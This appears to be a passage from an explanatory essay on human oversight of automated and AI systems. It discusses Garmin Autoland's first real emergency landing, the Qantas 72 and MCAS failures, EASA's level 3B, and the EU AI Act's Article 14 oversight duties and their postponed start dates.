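Garmin's Autoland, an automatic landing system carried by several small aircraft, chooses a runway, broadcasts its plan to air traffic control, lands the aircraft and stops it. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. In December 2025 it engaged automatically after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, and landed the aircraft near Denver. This was its first use from start to finish in a real emergency. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose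 to let the system continue.

That landing is weaker evidence for removing the human, since the pilots might well have landed safely themselves, but it shows automation handling an emergency that can impair people's judgement without their noticing. Airliners have long landed automatically in fog too thick for pilots to see the runway in time. In those landings, the pilots' main role is to abandon the landing if the equipment fails.

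Software that can overrule a pilot can also do so wrongly. The false commands on Qantas flight 72 injured more than a hundred people, and MCAS, which acted repeatedly on data from one unreliable sensor, contributed to two crashes. Like operators, such software should be judged by how many accidents it prevents minus how many it causes. The F-16 system does well by this measure because it acts rarely, briefly and in a situation that software can recognise with great confidence. EASA's level 3B allows for AI that people cannot override, for example to maintain safety after human oversight has been lost, but the agency's 2025 proposal does not cover that level.

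### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a general requirement for human oversight. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes some uses in critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and in proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
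- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it has done
- stop it safely, using a stop button or something similar

This list covers much of the safeguard argument, including people's ability to notice and understand problems, their willingness to disagree with the machine and their power to act. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, Article 14 does not specify how quickly people must be able to respond or require their evidence to be independent of the machine's.

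The clause on automation bias is unusual for a law, but making people aware of the bias has a limited effect. Students in Skitka's study still followed some wrong instructions after learning about it. A developer could warn users about over-reliance and give them a stop button without finding out whether they would press it.

The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, under which developers must show that people catch errors. The Act specifies no such test, and for critical infrastructure the developer normally assesses its own compliance without a prior outside check. Much will therefore depend on the technical standards that developers follow. A useful standard would require developers to test trained users on the system while it occasionally gave wrong advice, and to report how many errors the users caught and how many of the system's correct decisions they reversed.

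These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is partly uncertain how far the Act applies to power plants. It lists AI used as a *safety component* in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Its introductory text describes these components as directly protecting infrastructure but not being necessary for it to function. An AI that monitors for dangerous pressure seems to qualify. An AI that regulates a reactor's power is harder to classify because the plant could not run without that function, even though its failure could be more dangerous.

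The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. EU lawmakers must, however, take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Doing so is one purpose of EASA's 2025 proposal, and EASA has room to adapt the requirements to flight. A stop button is a good safeguard for a machine that can safely stand still, but an aircraft in the air needs something to keep flying it after the pilot presses the button.
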